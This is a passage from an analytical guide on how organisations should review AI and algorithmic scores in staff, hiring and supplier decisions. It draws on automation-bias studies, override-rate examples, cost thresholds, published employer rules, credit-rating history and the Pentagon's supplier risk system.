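| Shift rota and messages about swaps | She was not due to work that day |
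| Leave records | Her absence was approved or protected |
| Her own account | Any of these, by telling the reviewer which records to check |

Suppose the software flags an employee for 12 days of absence. Leave records explain seven of them, the rota shows that she had swapped shifts on two, and door records show that she was in the building on another. That leaves two unexplained absences, well below the threshold, so the reviewer should reject the flag. The reviewer should also report the leave problem, since the software has probably miscounted other people's leave too. The personnel department can confirm the dates of protected leave without revealing a diagnosis to the manager.

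Sources of evidence can be more or less independent of each other. If a time clock and a door system both take names from the same faulty staff list, they can agree and both be wrong. A supplier's risk score and a news summary may both depend on one press report. The subpostmasters' signed accounts were not independent of the Horizon figures they seemed to confirm.

### Which review designs work

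Even a reviewer with good evidence may give the tool's output too much weight, and organisations have tried several ways to prevent this. Most experiments on this come from laboratories, flight simulators and medicine, so their results may not carry over fully to decisions about staff or suppliers.

One option is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the score. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some designs forced participants to think first, for example by making them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. Participants accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than with simple explanations, though they tended to dislike the most effective designs.

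Making a judgement before seeing the AI's can also lead people to reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI assistance. Those who first recorded a provisional reading agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. Judging first is therefore better suited to a manager who has information the tool lacks, such as how her staff work, than to a recruiter who has only the same CV. It also gives the organisation a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the tool's assessment.

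Requiring reasons for agreement as well as disagreement means that reviewers can't avoid paperwork by agreeing. The evidence for this requirement is indirect. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that students in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. That supports holding reviewers responsible for being right, which is different from requiring a written reason. "I agree with the assessment" takes seconds to write, and a language model can produce a longer version just as quickly. A reason that names the document the reviewer checked and describes what she found is more useful because someone else can verify it.

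Explanations from the tool made no significant difference on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Vasconcelos and colleagues found in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that explanations reduced overreliance when they made the answer much easier to check. For a summary of complaints, a link from each sentence to the original complaint would probably help more than a paragraph on how the model reached its view, though links would not reveal complaints that the summary left out.

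How much a second reviewer adds depends on her independence. Two reviewers who each independently catch 60% of errors together miss only 16%, but if the second always accepts the first one's conclusion, they miss 40%, the same as one reviewer alone. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) describes a flight-simulator experiment in which two-person crews were as likely as individuals to follow wrong instructions from automation or to miss problems that it did not report. Training about automation bias reduced the first kind of mistake but not the second. The crew members worked together, so the result does not rule out a benefit from a second reviewer who sees neither the score nor her colleague's conclusion.

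Planted test cases are files with a known error that an organisation mixes in with real ones. Airports do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The method addresses people's tendency to overlook what they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Seeing errors also encourages people to check. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that people who had seen an automated aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, although some still followed it when it was wrong.

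An employer could plant a fictional applicant whose CV contradicts the tool's summary, as long as the file cannot take a real applicant's place on the shortlist. Of these designs, planted cases may be the most suitable for routine review, because they give reviewers practice and show how many errors reviewers catch. However, they cover only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, and reviewers may learn to recognise the planted cases.

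### What a 2% override rate means

Many organisations judge their reviewers by how often they override the AI tool, but a low override rate can mean either that the tool is good or that the reviewers are careless. Two offices could each have a rate of 2% for these different reasons, and it would take further data to tell them apart.

| Of 1,000 assessments | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 20 | 150 |
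| Wrong ones that reviewers corrected | 18 | 15 |
| Correct ones that reviewers changed | 2 | 5 |
| Total overrides | 20 (2%) | 20 (2%) |
| Wrong after review | 4 | 140 |

Office A has a good tool and careful reviewers, while office B has a poor tool and reviewers who miss nine errors in ten. The overrides alone would show little of this difference, because reviewers were right in 18 of 20 overrides in office A and 15 of 20 in office B. Most of office B's errors are in the assessments that reviewers accepted.

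The organisation therefore needs to check a random sample of accepted assessments. Someone who has not seen the score or the original reviewer's conclusion should judge each case, using evidence that the tool did not have. In a sample of 100, this checker could expect to find about 14 errors in office B and probably none in office A. Planting cases with known errors would also show the difference between the offices, if reviewers caught planted errors at the same rate as real ones, about 90% in office A and 10% in office B.

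Review logs can add weaker evidence. Opening a file does not prove that a reviewer read it, but someone who approves 40 assessments in ten minutes without opening any files has not reviewed them. Successful appeals are also useful evidence, though many people never appeal. If the organisation assigns cases at random and one reviewer overrides 6% while another overrides none, they are probably applying different standards. In hiring, even the independent check is only an approximation, because the organisation never learns how rejected applicants would have performed.

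In 2019, the ICO warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" its outputs, as quoted in Data Protection Report. Frequent agreement alone does not make a decision solely automated.

A minimum override rate would make decisions worse. If managers told office A to override 5% of assessments, its reviewers would have to change at least 30 correct ones.

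### Green's critique of oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, raises a more basic objection that better review designs may not answer. He surveyed 41 such policies and argues that people mostly lack the ability to provide the oversight required, so the policies legitimise faulty or controversial tools without correcting them. An agency can justify adopting a doubtful tool by saying that a person will check its output. When the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can escape responsibility by blaming that person.

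The absence software shows how this could happen in a company. The proper remedy is to connect the software to the leave records. If the employer instead appoints a reviewer without giving her those records, it can keep using the faulty tool and blame her for each error she misses.

People sometimes catch a tool's errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had produced some incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This evidence from real work weakens any claim that human oversight cannot succeed. But the staff were experienced and had information besides the score, so the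 result is weak evidence about how well a manager who sees only a number would catch errors.

Another reply is that review has purposes besides accuracy. A reviewer can listen to the person concerned, explain the decision and recognise circumstances the tool's designers never considered. An employee may reasonably want this even if the software makes fewer mistakes than her manager. The argument supports only real reviews, since the Uber drivers had no personal contact with anyone and so got none of these benefits from a symbolic review.

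Simply repealing review requirements could leave people with less protection, because employers could then use the same faulty tools with no check. Green instead wants institutional oversight to become the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and produce evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the tool only if the public approved.

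A private employer has no voters to consult, so it would need a substitute, such as a works council or an independent auditor. These bodies can also approve things without much thought, and they would have to repeat their review whenever the vendor changed the model. But they can compare outcomes across thousands of people, which a manager reviewing single cases cannot do. The group bias in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment was visible only at that level. A works council is unlikely to know about one employee's swapped shifts, though, so approval in advance cannot replace a review of her case.

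Companies can adopt Green's demand for evidence more easily than his democratic process. Before using the absence software, the employer could plant 50 faulty flags and see how many its reviewers catch under normal working conditions. If they miss most, the employer should fix the software, give reviewers better evidence and more time, or not use the flags for discipline.

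## Rules for when a manager may act

A permission is a rule that sets out in advance which decisions a manager may base on an AI assessment and what she must do first, so she does not have to interpret a phrase like "AI supports human judgement" each time she sees a score. For example, an employer whose reviewers miss most planted errors might forbid managers to use the tool's flags for discipline but let them use the flags to choose which files to read first.

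### A table of permissions

A manager should have less freedom to act on an assessment when a mistake would do serious harm, and less still when nobody could undo that harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, similarly recommends formal, fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high and allows lighter checks where it is low. A manager's freedom to act should also depend on the quality of the evidence. The table below combines these factors. "Tested" means that the organisation has compared the tool's output with what happened in similar cases.

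| Decision | Tested, and independent evidence agrees | Tested, but nobody has checked this case | Untested for this purpose, or other evidence contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor and easy to reverse, such as asking a supplier for a missing certificate | Act | Act | Act after a check |
| Either serious or hard to reverse, such as dropping a supplier that the company could take back later | Act | Act after a check | Do not use |
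| Serious and hard to reverse, such as dismissing an employee | Refer upward | Do not use | Do not use |

A check can move a case to another column. Suppose a manager wants to dismiss the customer service agent the software rated as poor. Nobody has checked the rating, so she may not use it. If call recordings and leave records support the rating, the case moves to the left-hand column and she refers it to someone more senior. If the leave records explain the low output, the case moves to the right-hand column and she still may not use the rating.

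The organisation should judge severity by the effect on the person or firm concerned. A large payroll provider can lose one customer without much trouble, whereas a cleaning firm that makes most of its sales to that customer may have to close. The two non-renewals belong in different rows, even though the contract manager might regard both as routine.

It is safer to classify a document by the most serious decision likely to rest on it. Appraisals, for example, feed into promotions, bonuses and layoffs, and the employment lawyer Lauren Hicks told Bloomberg Government that every later decision "inherits that bias" if the appraisal is flawed. They are easy to misclassify because drafting one with AI looks minor when the manager can rewrite the text.

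Large-scale recruitment is the hardest case for the permission table. Missing out on a job is serious for a qualified applicant and hard to reverse once someone else has it, so a manager could not reject 380 unread applications because of a ranking. An employer that cannot read them all may be tempted to classify these rejections as minor. It would do better to filter on something anyone can verify, such as a required licence, and then read more files. Some employers do not realise that they are making automated decisions, according to an article on the legal directory Chambers about the British regulator's talks with employers. A permission table does not cover decisions that nobody has listed, and legal bans on sole reliance apply whatever the table allows.

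### When a flag is enough to drop a supplier

For some decisions, a company can calculate how likely the bad outcome must be before it acts. Suppose that wrongly dropping a sound supplier costs €300,000, because the company has to find and set up a replacement it did not need. Keeping a supplier that fails costs €700,000 in missed deliveries and emergency purchases. If p is the chance that the supplier will fail, then:

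expected cost of dropping = (1 − p) × 300,000

expected cost of keeping = p × 700,000

Dropping is cheaper when p is above 300,000 ÷ (300,000 + 700,000), or 30%. In the earlier example of 10,000 suppliers, a flagged supplier had a 27% chance of failure, so a flag alone does not justify dropping it. Dropping a flagged supplier would cost €219,000 on average, and keeping it €189,000. These figures are close, so the decision depends on fairly precise estimates. If a wrongful drop cost €250,000, the threshold would fall to 26% and the flag would be enough.

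The company could instead send someone to visit the supplier. Suppose the visitor is right 80% of the time, both about suppliers that will fail and about sound ones. Visits to all 670 flagged suppliers would then give these results:

| Of 670 flagged suppliers | Visitor reports trouble | Visitor finds nothing wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Will fail | 144 | 36 |
| Sound | 98 | 392 |
| Chance of failure | 60% | 8% |

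The company should drop the suppliers in the first column and keep those in the second. Its mistakes would then cost €54.6 million, compared with €126 million if it kept all 670 without visiting them. The saving is about €107,000 per supplier, so a visit is worthwhile if it costs less.

A visit is useful only if its result could change the decision. An unflagged supplier has a 0.2% chance of failure, and a bad report would raise this to about 0.9%, far below the 30% at which the company would drop it. Where one supplier in ten fails, a flagged supplier has a 67% chance of failure, and even a good report would lower this only to 33%. The company would drop that supplier whatever the visitor found, unless it could arrange a more reliable check.

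The calculation assumes that the visitor's mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. If she reads the flag before she goes and asks about the same late accounts, a bad report adds less evidence than the calculation implies. The calculation also assumes that every failure is equally expensive and that the company can absorb the loss. A factory that would have to shut down without a certain part should act at a lower chance of failure. Finally, the calculation allows only two choices, although the company could often keep the supplier and line up a second one.

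The method works poorly for dismissals. Suppose wrongly dismissing an employee costs the employer €20,000 in recruitment and legal fees, and keeping someone who is stealing costs €30,000. The same formula would justify dismissal whenever the chance of theft exceeded 40%, so the employer could dismiss people who were more likely innocent than guilty. Most of the harm of a wrongful dismissal falls on the employee, who loses her income and perhaps her reputation, and the employer's figures leave that out. Adding a sum for her loss would raise the threshold, but the employer would still be relying on averages. A buyer may reasonably do that when choosing suppliers, because the buyer is predicting an event. An employer that accuses someone of theft is making a claim about what she did, and owes her evidence about her own conduct.

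The method also needs a probability, so nobody can compare a CV rating of 7 out of 10 with a 30% threshold until the organisation knows what happened to the people who scored 7.

### What published rules permit

Most rules that employers have published are simpler than a table. They list what managers may and may not do with AI, usually for appraisals.

JPMorgan Chase's limits on AI in appraisals cover scores, promotions and pay, according to Carrier Management (2025). Finextra, citing the Financial Times, adds that the bank's guidance calls AI a "starting point" and makes staff responsible for what they submit. The limit on the final score is clear, but it is less clear how the rules apply when a manager bases the score she chooses on a chatbot's assessment. For example, she might ask the chatbot to summarise a year of feedback, read that the employee's work was "solid but inconsistent",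 and then enter a three.

The University of North Carolina at Charlotte sets a similar limit and gives more detailed instructions. *What Not to Do When Using AI for Employee Evaluations* tells managers not to rely on AI for ratings or decisions, let it inflate performance, paste its text without reviewing it, or enter confidential details. *General Tips for Managers Using AI Effectively* (2026) warns them to keep names and "personnel issues" out of prompts, yet recommends using the manager's own notes and the employee's self-appraisal as input. Managers would find it hard to follow both pieces of advice, since appraisal notes consist largely of personnel issues.

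The University of Michigan's *Performance Evaluations* suggests using AI to organise feedback, turn notes into examples of behaviour and write consistent summaries across several reviews, while supervisors remain fully responsible for the substance and final wording. A language model asked for a concrete example may add a detail that is not in the notes, so the supervisor would have to check each example against them.

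Texas Tech University's *AI In Grading & Evaluations* does not approve generative AI for evaluating staff performance, pending fuller guidelines from the university. It cites possible bias, weaker accountability and the importance of the supervisor's "authentic voice". This rule is easier to understand than a list of permitted tasks, but a supervisor might still be unsure whether she may use a chatbot to correct the grammar in her evaluation.

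The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* divides the federal government's automated systems into four levels by the size of their impact and how far it can be reversed. As the directive stood in April 2024, systems at levels I and II, whose effects are usually reversible and brief, could decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, a human had to make the final decision. A level III system also needed approval from the head of the department before it could operate, and a level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Canada reviews the directive every two years, so these terms may have changed since.

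Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers not only fully automated decisions but also any score, recommendation or summary that an official sees while making a decision about a person or a business. This includes CV-screening tools and systems that help decide whether to investigate someone's conduct. Many of the laws on reliance do not cover decisions about whether to investigate.

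| Rule-maker | Permits | Forbids | Leaves vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Help with writing appraisals | AI-assigned scores, pay and promotion decisions | Whether a manager may take her opinion from a summary |
| UNC Charlotte | Organising notes, changing tone and length | Relying on AI for ratings or decisions | How to use notes without entering personnel issues |
| University of Michigan | Drafts, examples and summaries | Replacing human judgement | How thoroughly to check the text |
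| Texas Tech University | Nothing yet for staff evaluations | Generative AI in evaluating performance | Whether correcting the wording counts |
| Canadian federal government | Automated decisions at the two lower levels | Automated final decisions at the two upper levels | How good the evidence must be in each case |

None of these rules depends on how strong the evidence is in a particular case. The employers' rules permit some tasks and forbid others, and Canada classifies whole systems. A level II system can therefore refuse somebody on weak evidence without a human looking at the file. The official who runs the programme using the system is also responsible for completing the assessment that sets its level, and may prefer a low one. Canada requires departments to publish the results, so outsiders can at least question them.

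Other companies sell tools that make the judgement JPMorgan reserves for managers. Talent Signal, from the payroll company Rippling, analyses a new employee's first 90 days of work and labels the person "high potential", "typical" or "pay attention", according to Carrier Management. Managers can respond with a thumbs up or down, but a thumbs up records only that the manager agreed, without showing that they checked anything. Under the table above, it would not support a decision to let someone go.

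People disagree about whether drafting appraisals with AI is harmless. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told the same outlet that AI can often be more objective than a human manager, but that employees may dismiss praise if they doubt it came from their boss. Chatbots also tend to flatter, which could hide poor performance. Raconteur, a British business publication, argues that managers who hand over the writing turn appraisals into a box-ticking exercise. Benjamin Levick, who leads AI at the card company Ramp, responds to such criticism that a manager with only a few hours may otherwise base an appraisal on 2% of an employee's work. His argument supports using AI to find and condense evidence but not to grade it, and he says he would dislike being graded by a machine himself.

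### The case for limiting discretion

These rules restrict what managers may take from AI. There is also evidence for restricting how freely they depart from a tested score.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the rating but did not require them to follow it. After the firms introduced the test, new employees stayed about 25% longer. Longer stays matter in these jobs because half of those hired leave within 99 days and spend their first weeks in paid training.

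The researchers then asked whether managers improved on the test when they overruled it. In their model, a manager values an applicant at

U = (1 − k)a + kb

where a is what the applicant is worth to the firm, b is anything else that draws the manager to the applicant, including a mistaken impression, and k, between 0 and 1, is how much weight b gets. A manager with useful private information about a will overrule the test more often, but so will a manager with a high k. The number of exceptions therefore cannot show which kind of manager she is. The quality of the people she hires can, because exceptions based on good information should produce better employees.

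A manager made an exception each time she hired a yellow applicant over an unhired green one, or a red applicant over an unhired yellow or green one. To compare managers who had different applicant pools, the researchers divided each manager's exceptions by the largest number she could have made. For example, a manager who hires one green and one yellow from a pool of ten greens and five yellows makes nine exceptions, because nine greens go unhired. Hiring two yellows would have made 20 exceptions, so her exception rate is 9 ÷ 20, or 45%. The average rate was 22%.

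Managers with higher exception rates hired people who left sooner. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of exception rates was associated with stays about 15% shorter. Hourly output, which was available for about a quarter of those hired, was no better under managers who made more exceptions, so these managers did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in exchange for more productive employees.

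The study is limited because the researchers did not randomly assign which managers overruled the test. They also could not see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down would appear to have overruled it. They found the same pattern in pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this error is less likely. They also compared managers who worked at the same location and had similar applicants, which deals with the most obvious alternative explanations.

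Another experiment limits discretion at an earlier stage, when the employer gathers information. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company hiring customer service staff in the Philippines. Some applicants had an interview with a human recruiter, some had one with an AI voice agent that followed the same guide, and others could choose between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on recruitment tools, notes that the experiment's main results compare the 53,660 applications assigned directly to a human or an AI interviewer.

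Offers went to 9.73% of the applicants assigned to the AI and 8.70% of those assigned to a human. Applicants in the AI group were also 17% more likely to be hired and still in the job after a month, partly because they received more offers. Among applicants who accepted an offer, the AI group was 6% more likely to still be in the job a month later. In a newer version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no fall in the productivity of those hired, and attribute the gains to interviews that were more consistent but still responded to each applicant.

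The AI interviews also had drawbacks. About 5% of applicants ended theirs because they did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% had technical problems. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI-led interview as a human one. Jabarian discloses that he accepted an unpaid advisory post at the partner company after the study ended. The experiment is good evidence for a standard way of questioning applicants for entry-level jobs, but it is no evidence for letting AI choose among them, because the AI did not make that choice.

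### Objections to limiting discretion

Hoffman and colleagues do not conclude that firms should ban exceptions, because limits could demoralise managers and would be a mistake for managers who have valuable information. The people making hiring decisions in their study generally did not supervise the employees afterwards, and the work was simple and individual. They cite other research in which managers' discretion was useful in a skilled profession, and in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals provided valuable information that CVs and other quantitative measures lacked. A manager appraising her own team is closer to those cases, since she may know about the medical leave.

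There was also more reason to trust the test in their study than most AI assessments, because its maker had matched applicants' answers with later performance in the same kind of job. An employer that asks a language model to rate CVs usually has no such evidence, so a manager who overrules the rating may be correcting it.

Capping the number of exceptions, a compromise that appears in theoretical work the paper cites, could prevent the human review that the law requires. Suppose a manager may overrule the ranking five times a month and has already done so. She no longer has the authority to change the result for the next applicant, so under California's privacy regulations the employer would be deciding without human involvement. Under a safer rule, managers could make any exception for which they can name evidence that the tool lacked, and a second person would look at the exceptions of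 managers whose earlier ones turned out badly. Managers would keep their authority, and careful ones would have little extra work.

### Checking a rule over time

A rule can become wrong even if the tool doesn't change. If the share of suppliers that fail rises from 2% to 10%, a flagged supplier's chance of failing rises from 27% to 67%, which is above the 30% threshold. Canada's guide requires departments to reassess a system when they use it on a different population or for a different service, but not for routine maintenance. A company could also reassess when the failure rate or its own costs change.

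To learn whether the rule works, the organisation has to compare its decisions with what happened afterwards, but it knows the outcomes only for the cases that earlier decisions let through. This is called the selective-labels problem. Suppose the company drops the 242 suppliers with bad reports and keeps the other 428 flagged ones. If about 36 of the 428 fail within the year, the visits are working roughly as expected for that group, whereas 115 failures would suggest that the visits add nothing. The company cannot find out how many of the 242 would have failed if it had kept them. If visitors became too strict and most of the suppliers they condemned were sound, the company would see only a reassuringly low failure rate among the suppliers it kept.

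The missing outcomes can also distort comparisons between the cases that remain. In the hiring study, green employees stayed 12 days longer on average than yellow ones. Managers may have hired yellow applicants only when something else about them was impressive. If so, the gap among all applicants would be larger, and an employer that looked only at its own staff would underrate the test.

Hoffman and colleagues partly avoided the problem by following applicants whom a manager had passed over in one month but who were hired later. Green applicants who had lost out to a yellow applicant stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicant did, although this estimate is imprecise. Those who had lost out to a red applicant stayed about 14% longer than the red applicant did. This method still leaves out applicants who were never hired.

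A company can recover more of the missing outcomes by sometimes acting against its own rule. It might interview a few low-ranked applicants chosen at random, or keep a few suppliers that it would otherwise drop. With suppliers, this costs almost nothing near the threshold of a 30% chance of failure, where keeping and dropping a supplier cost the same on average. At 60%, keeping a supplier costs about €300,000 more on average than dropping it. However, the company learns little from cases near the threshold about whether the extreme scores are right.

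Suppliers are sometimes easier to track than applicants, because insolvency is usually public even after a contract ends. The company should still be careful about treating a later insolvency as proof that it was right, since losing the contract may have caused it. Deliberately acting against the rule is harder to justify for dismissals, and no employer should dismiss people at random to test a score. An employer could instead send a random sample of proposed dismissals to a second investigator who has not seen the score, before anyone loses a job.

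## Supplier scores, credit ratings and AI-assisted bid evaluation

A company is usually freer to drop a supplier than to dismiss an employee. A private company may generally stop buying from a supplier for almost any reason, including a score that nobody has checked. The main limit is its contract with the supplier. Public bodies also have to follow procurement law, and the first detailed court ruling on officials who looked at AI evaluations of competing bids came under that law.

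### What a supplier can demand

The GDPR protects living people, and its preamble excludes data about companies. A limited company with a poor risk score therefore cannot use the GDPR to demand the data behind the score or a human review. But the people in the company keep their own rights. If a vendor marks a haulage firm down because its director was reportedly once bankrupt, the director can ask to see that record and have it corrected. It is less clear whether she could also challenge the firm's score.

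A sole trader is a supplier, but she and her business are the same person in law. A self-employed electrician's late payments are therefore data about her, and she can ask for a copy and have mistakes corrected. If her customers nearly always drop electricians with low scores, she could also rely on the SCHUFA judgment on credit scores. An electrician who does the same work through a one-person company would find that argument much harder to make. The buyer's software probably scores both electricians the same way, and the supplier list may not record which one is a sole trader. The buyer could mark the sole traders on its list or let every small supplier see and correct its data, which would also catch errors about companies.

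A company has to rely on its contract, which may set out how the customer scores its work and what follows from a bad score. In the English case *Mid Essex Hospital Services NHS Trust v Compass Group* (2013), a hospital trust gave its catering and cleaning contractor points for each failure. The points reduced the contractor's pay, and enough of them within six months allowed the trust to end the contract. People awarded the points, and some awards were absurd, such as a deduction of about £84,000 for out-of-date chocolate mousse. The Court of Appeal still refused to add a general duty not to award points arbitrarily, because the contract already contained precise rules for calculating them, which the contractor could enforce.

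A supplier would probably be in a similar position if it signed a contract that lets the customer leave whenever the supplier's score from a vendor's AI drops below 50. If the vendor calculated the score as the contract describes, the supplier may have few grounds to object, even if the score is wrong about its business. A supplier that wants the right to see and correct the data should ask for it before signing.

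Public bodies owe bidders more, including equal treatment and evaluation against criteria published in advance. In *Fratelli Costanzo v Comune di Milano* (1989), the city of Milan had sought bids for building work on a football stadium for the 1990 World Cup. Under Italian rules, it automatically excluded any bid below a threshold based on the average bid. A very low price may mean that a builder will cut corners or run out of money, or that it has found a better method. The EU's Court of Justice held that the authority could not exclude a bid by formula alone and first had to let the bidder explain its price. The authority could still use the formula to pick out bids for closer examination, as a cautious buyer would use an AI flag.

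### Credit ratings and mechanistic reliance

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Most ratings are not AI assessments, because analysts at agencies such as Moody's and S&P assign them, but they are the best precedent for what can happen when thousands of organisations tie their decisions to the same few scores. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the largest economies, published its *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (2010) to end mechanistic reliance on ratings.

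Before the financial crisis of 2008, regulators, fund managers and lenders had written credit ratings into their rules, a practice the FSB called "hard-wiring". A pension fund might be allowed to hold only bonds rated BBB− or better, known as investment grade. A bank might need less capital for highly rated assets, and a trading contract might require a company to provide more collateral if its rating fell. These rules were easy to apply and check, and they stopped traders from rationalising risky purchases.

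The rules caused trouble through their combined effect. Suppose 50 funds hold a manufacturer's bonds, and each must sell if the rating falls below BBB−. A downgrade from BBB+ to BBB forces none of them to sell. A later downgrade from BBB− to BB+ may reflect an equally small rise in risk, yet it forces all 50 to sell at once. The bonds lose value, the manufacturer has to pay more to borrow, and it becomes more likely to default than it was when the agency downgraded it. The FSB called such jumps "cliff effects" and blamed hard-wired ratings for herding, because the rules pushed many investors to do the same thing at the same time.

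The insurer AIG reached such a cliff in September 2008. When the agencies downgraded it, its trading partners could demand billions of dollars in extra collateral that it could not raise, and the next day the US Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. AIG's losses stemmed from its bets on mortgages, but the rating clauses helped determine when it had to post collateral and how much it needed at once.

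The FSB asked authorities to remove credit ratings from laws and regulations wherever possible or find suitable alternatives. It expected banks and investors to make their own credit judgements, though they could still use ratings as one input. It also wanted central banks to avoid sudden, large changes in the assets they would accept.

Removing the ratings proved easier than ending the habit of relying on a measure mechanically. In its 2014 review of how members had applied the principles, the FSB warned that substitute measures could bring back the old problem if firms relied on them just as mechanically. A threshold based on bond prices, for instance, might force sales more often than one based on ratings, because prices move every day. A purchasing department that replaces "no supplier rated below BBB−" with "no supplier with an AI risk score above 70" is still applying a cutoff mechanically.

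Buyers would probably herd more slowly than investors. They set their own thresholds and cannot leave a supplier until their contracts allow it, whereas a fund can sell a bond in minutes. But a parts maker that loses three large customers in a year may still be unable to replace them.

A graded response would make the effect of crossing a threshold less abrupt. The buyer might ask for recent accounts at a score of 50, visit the factory at 60, and line up a second source at 70, with a person deciding at each stage whether to go further. During the visit, the buyer would also make its own judgement, as the FSB expected investors to do.

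Strict thresholds do stop a buyer from keeping a failing supplier just because its owner is a friend. They may also prevent poor judgement calls, since the hiring study by Hoffman and colleagues suggests that managers who often overrule a well-tested score may do worse than the score. A company can keep much of this benefit by requiring a review whenever a score crosses the threshold, so that the buyer has to consider a bad score but can still keep the supplier.

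### The Pentagon's supplier scores

The US Defense Department gives its purchasing officers written instructions for using supplier scores. Its Supplier Performance Risk System uses data on items, prices, quality and deliveries from government contract records to produce risk assessments, which it updates daily. The system is statistical and does not need a language model. A rule the department adopted in March 2023 defines three measures.

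| Measure | What it estimates | What the officer uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Item risk | The chance that a product, in its intended use, will cause safety problems, harm a mission or lose money | Deciding whether the purchase itself carries a high risk |
| Price risk | Whether the proposed price fits what the government has paid before | Checking the price |
| Supplier risk | The chance that the supplier will perform badly or expose the supply chain to interference | Comparing bidders |

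The system assigns colours by comparing vendors' results, so a colour shows only how a vendor ranks against the others. Suppose the worst 5% always receive red. If all 1,000 vendors of a part deliver at least 97% of orders on time, 50 are still red, although any of the 1,000 would be acceptable. If the whole industry is in trouble, a vendor with a good colour may deliver a third of its orders late. An officer who needs the parts by June would learn more from the vendors' delivery records.

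Under the 2023 rule, contracting officers "shall consider" the assessments if they are available. They may not rely solely on the price risk assessment to decide whether a price is fair, and they may not treat a bidder favourably or unfavourably because it has no score. Officers may also consider any other relevant information. Bidders can see their own assessments and challenge them through a set procedure, but they cannot see their competitors' assessments.

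Most laws on reliance limit how much weight an assessment can carry, as California's ban on sole reliance does. The Pentagon's rule mainly sets a minimum, since the officer has to look at the score whether or not she trusts it. It explicitly bans sole reliance only for price. It also protects unscored bidders less than it seems to, because a new firm whose missing score is treated as neutral is still at a disadvantage if the officer gives another bidder credit for a top colour.

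The federal government has been rewriting its procurement rules since 2025, and the Defense Department's revised rules began to apply in February 2026. The rewrite moved or deleted many provisions, so a bidder should read the notice in its solicitation (the document that invites bids) before relying on the 2023 wording.

The same system stores cybersecurity scores, which range from −203 to 110. Contractors calculate many of these scores themselves. According to the Justice Department, the defence contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its true score was −142, but it did not correct the entry until June 2023, three months after the government had subpoenaed it. MORSECORP agreed in 2025 to pay $4.6 million. For more than two years, any official who opened the record would have seen a nearly perfect score and could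 not have told from the number alone that the contractor had supplied it and nobody had checked it.

### Supplier scores in private companies

Private buyers rarely publish what happened to the suppliers they scored, and claims about the accuracy of commercial scores tend to come from the companies that sell them. Academic work on bankruptcy prediction gives a more independent guide. The best-known model is the Z-score, which the economist Edward Altman published in 1968:

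Z = 1.2A + 1.4B + 3.3C + 0.6D + 1.0E

A is working capital, B is retained earnings, C is profit before interest and tax, and E is sales, each divided by the firm's total assets. D is the market value of the firm's shares divided by its total liabilities. A score below 1.81 indicates distress, a score above 2.99 indicates safety, and scores in between fall in a grey zone.

Altman fitted the formula to 66 manufacturers, half of which had gone bankrupt. Using accounts from the year before, it classified 31 of the 33 bankrupt firms and 32 of the 33 survivors correctly, about 95% overall. But far fewer than half of a typical buyer's suppliers will fail. If 2% fail and the error rates stay the same, a supplier that the formula marks as failing has about a 39% chance of failing. Even that is optimistic, since a formula usually performs best on the data it was fitted to. Altman later reported that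 between 15% and 20% of all firms were scoring in the distress zone. If the formula wrongly marks 15% of surviving suppliers as failing, the chance falls to about 11%.

Altman's Z-score formula lets a buyer see why a supplier scored badly. A commercial AI score may combine more data and predict better, but the buyer can't check whether it predicts better without a record of past scores and what happened to those suppliers. The original Z-score requires a share price, which most small suppliers do not have. Altman produced other versions for unlisted firms, and a buyer that uses the wrong version will get a score that looks as precise as the correct one.

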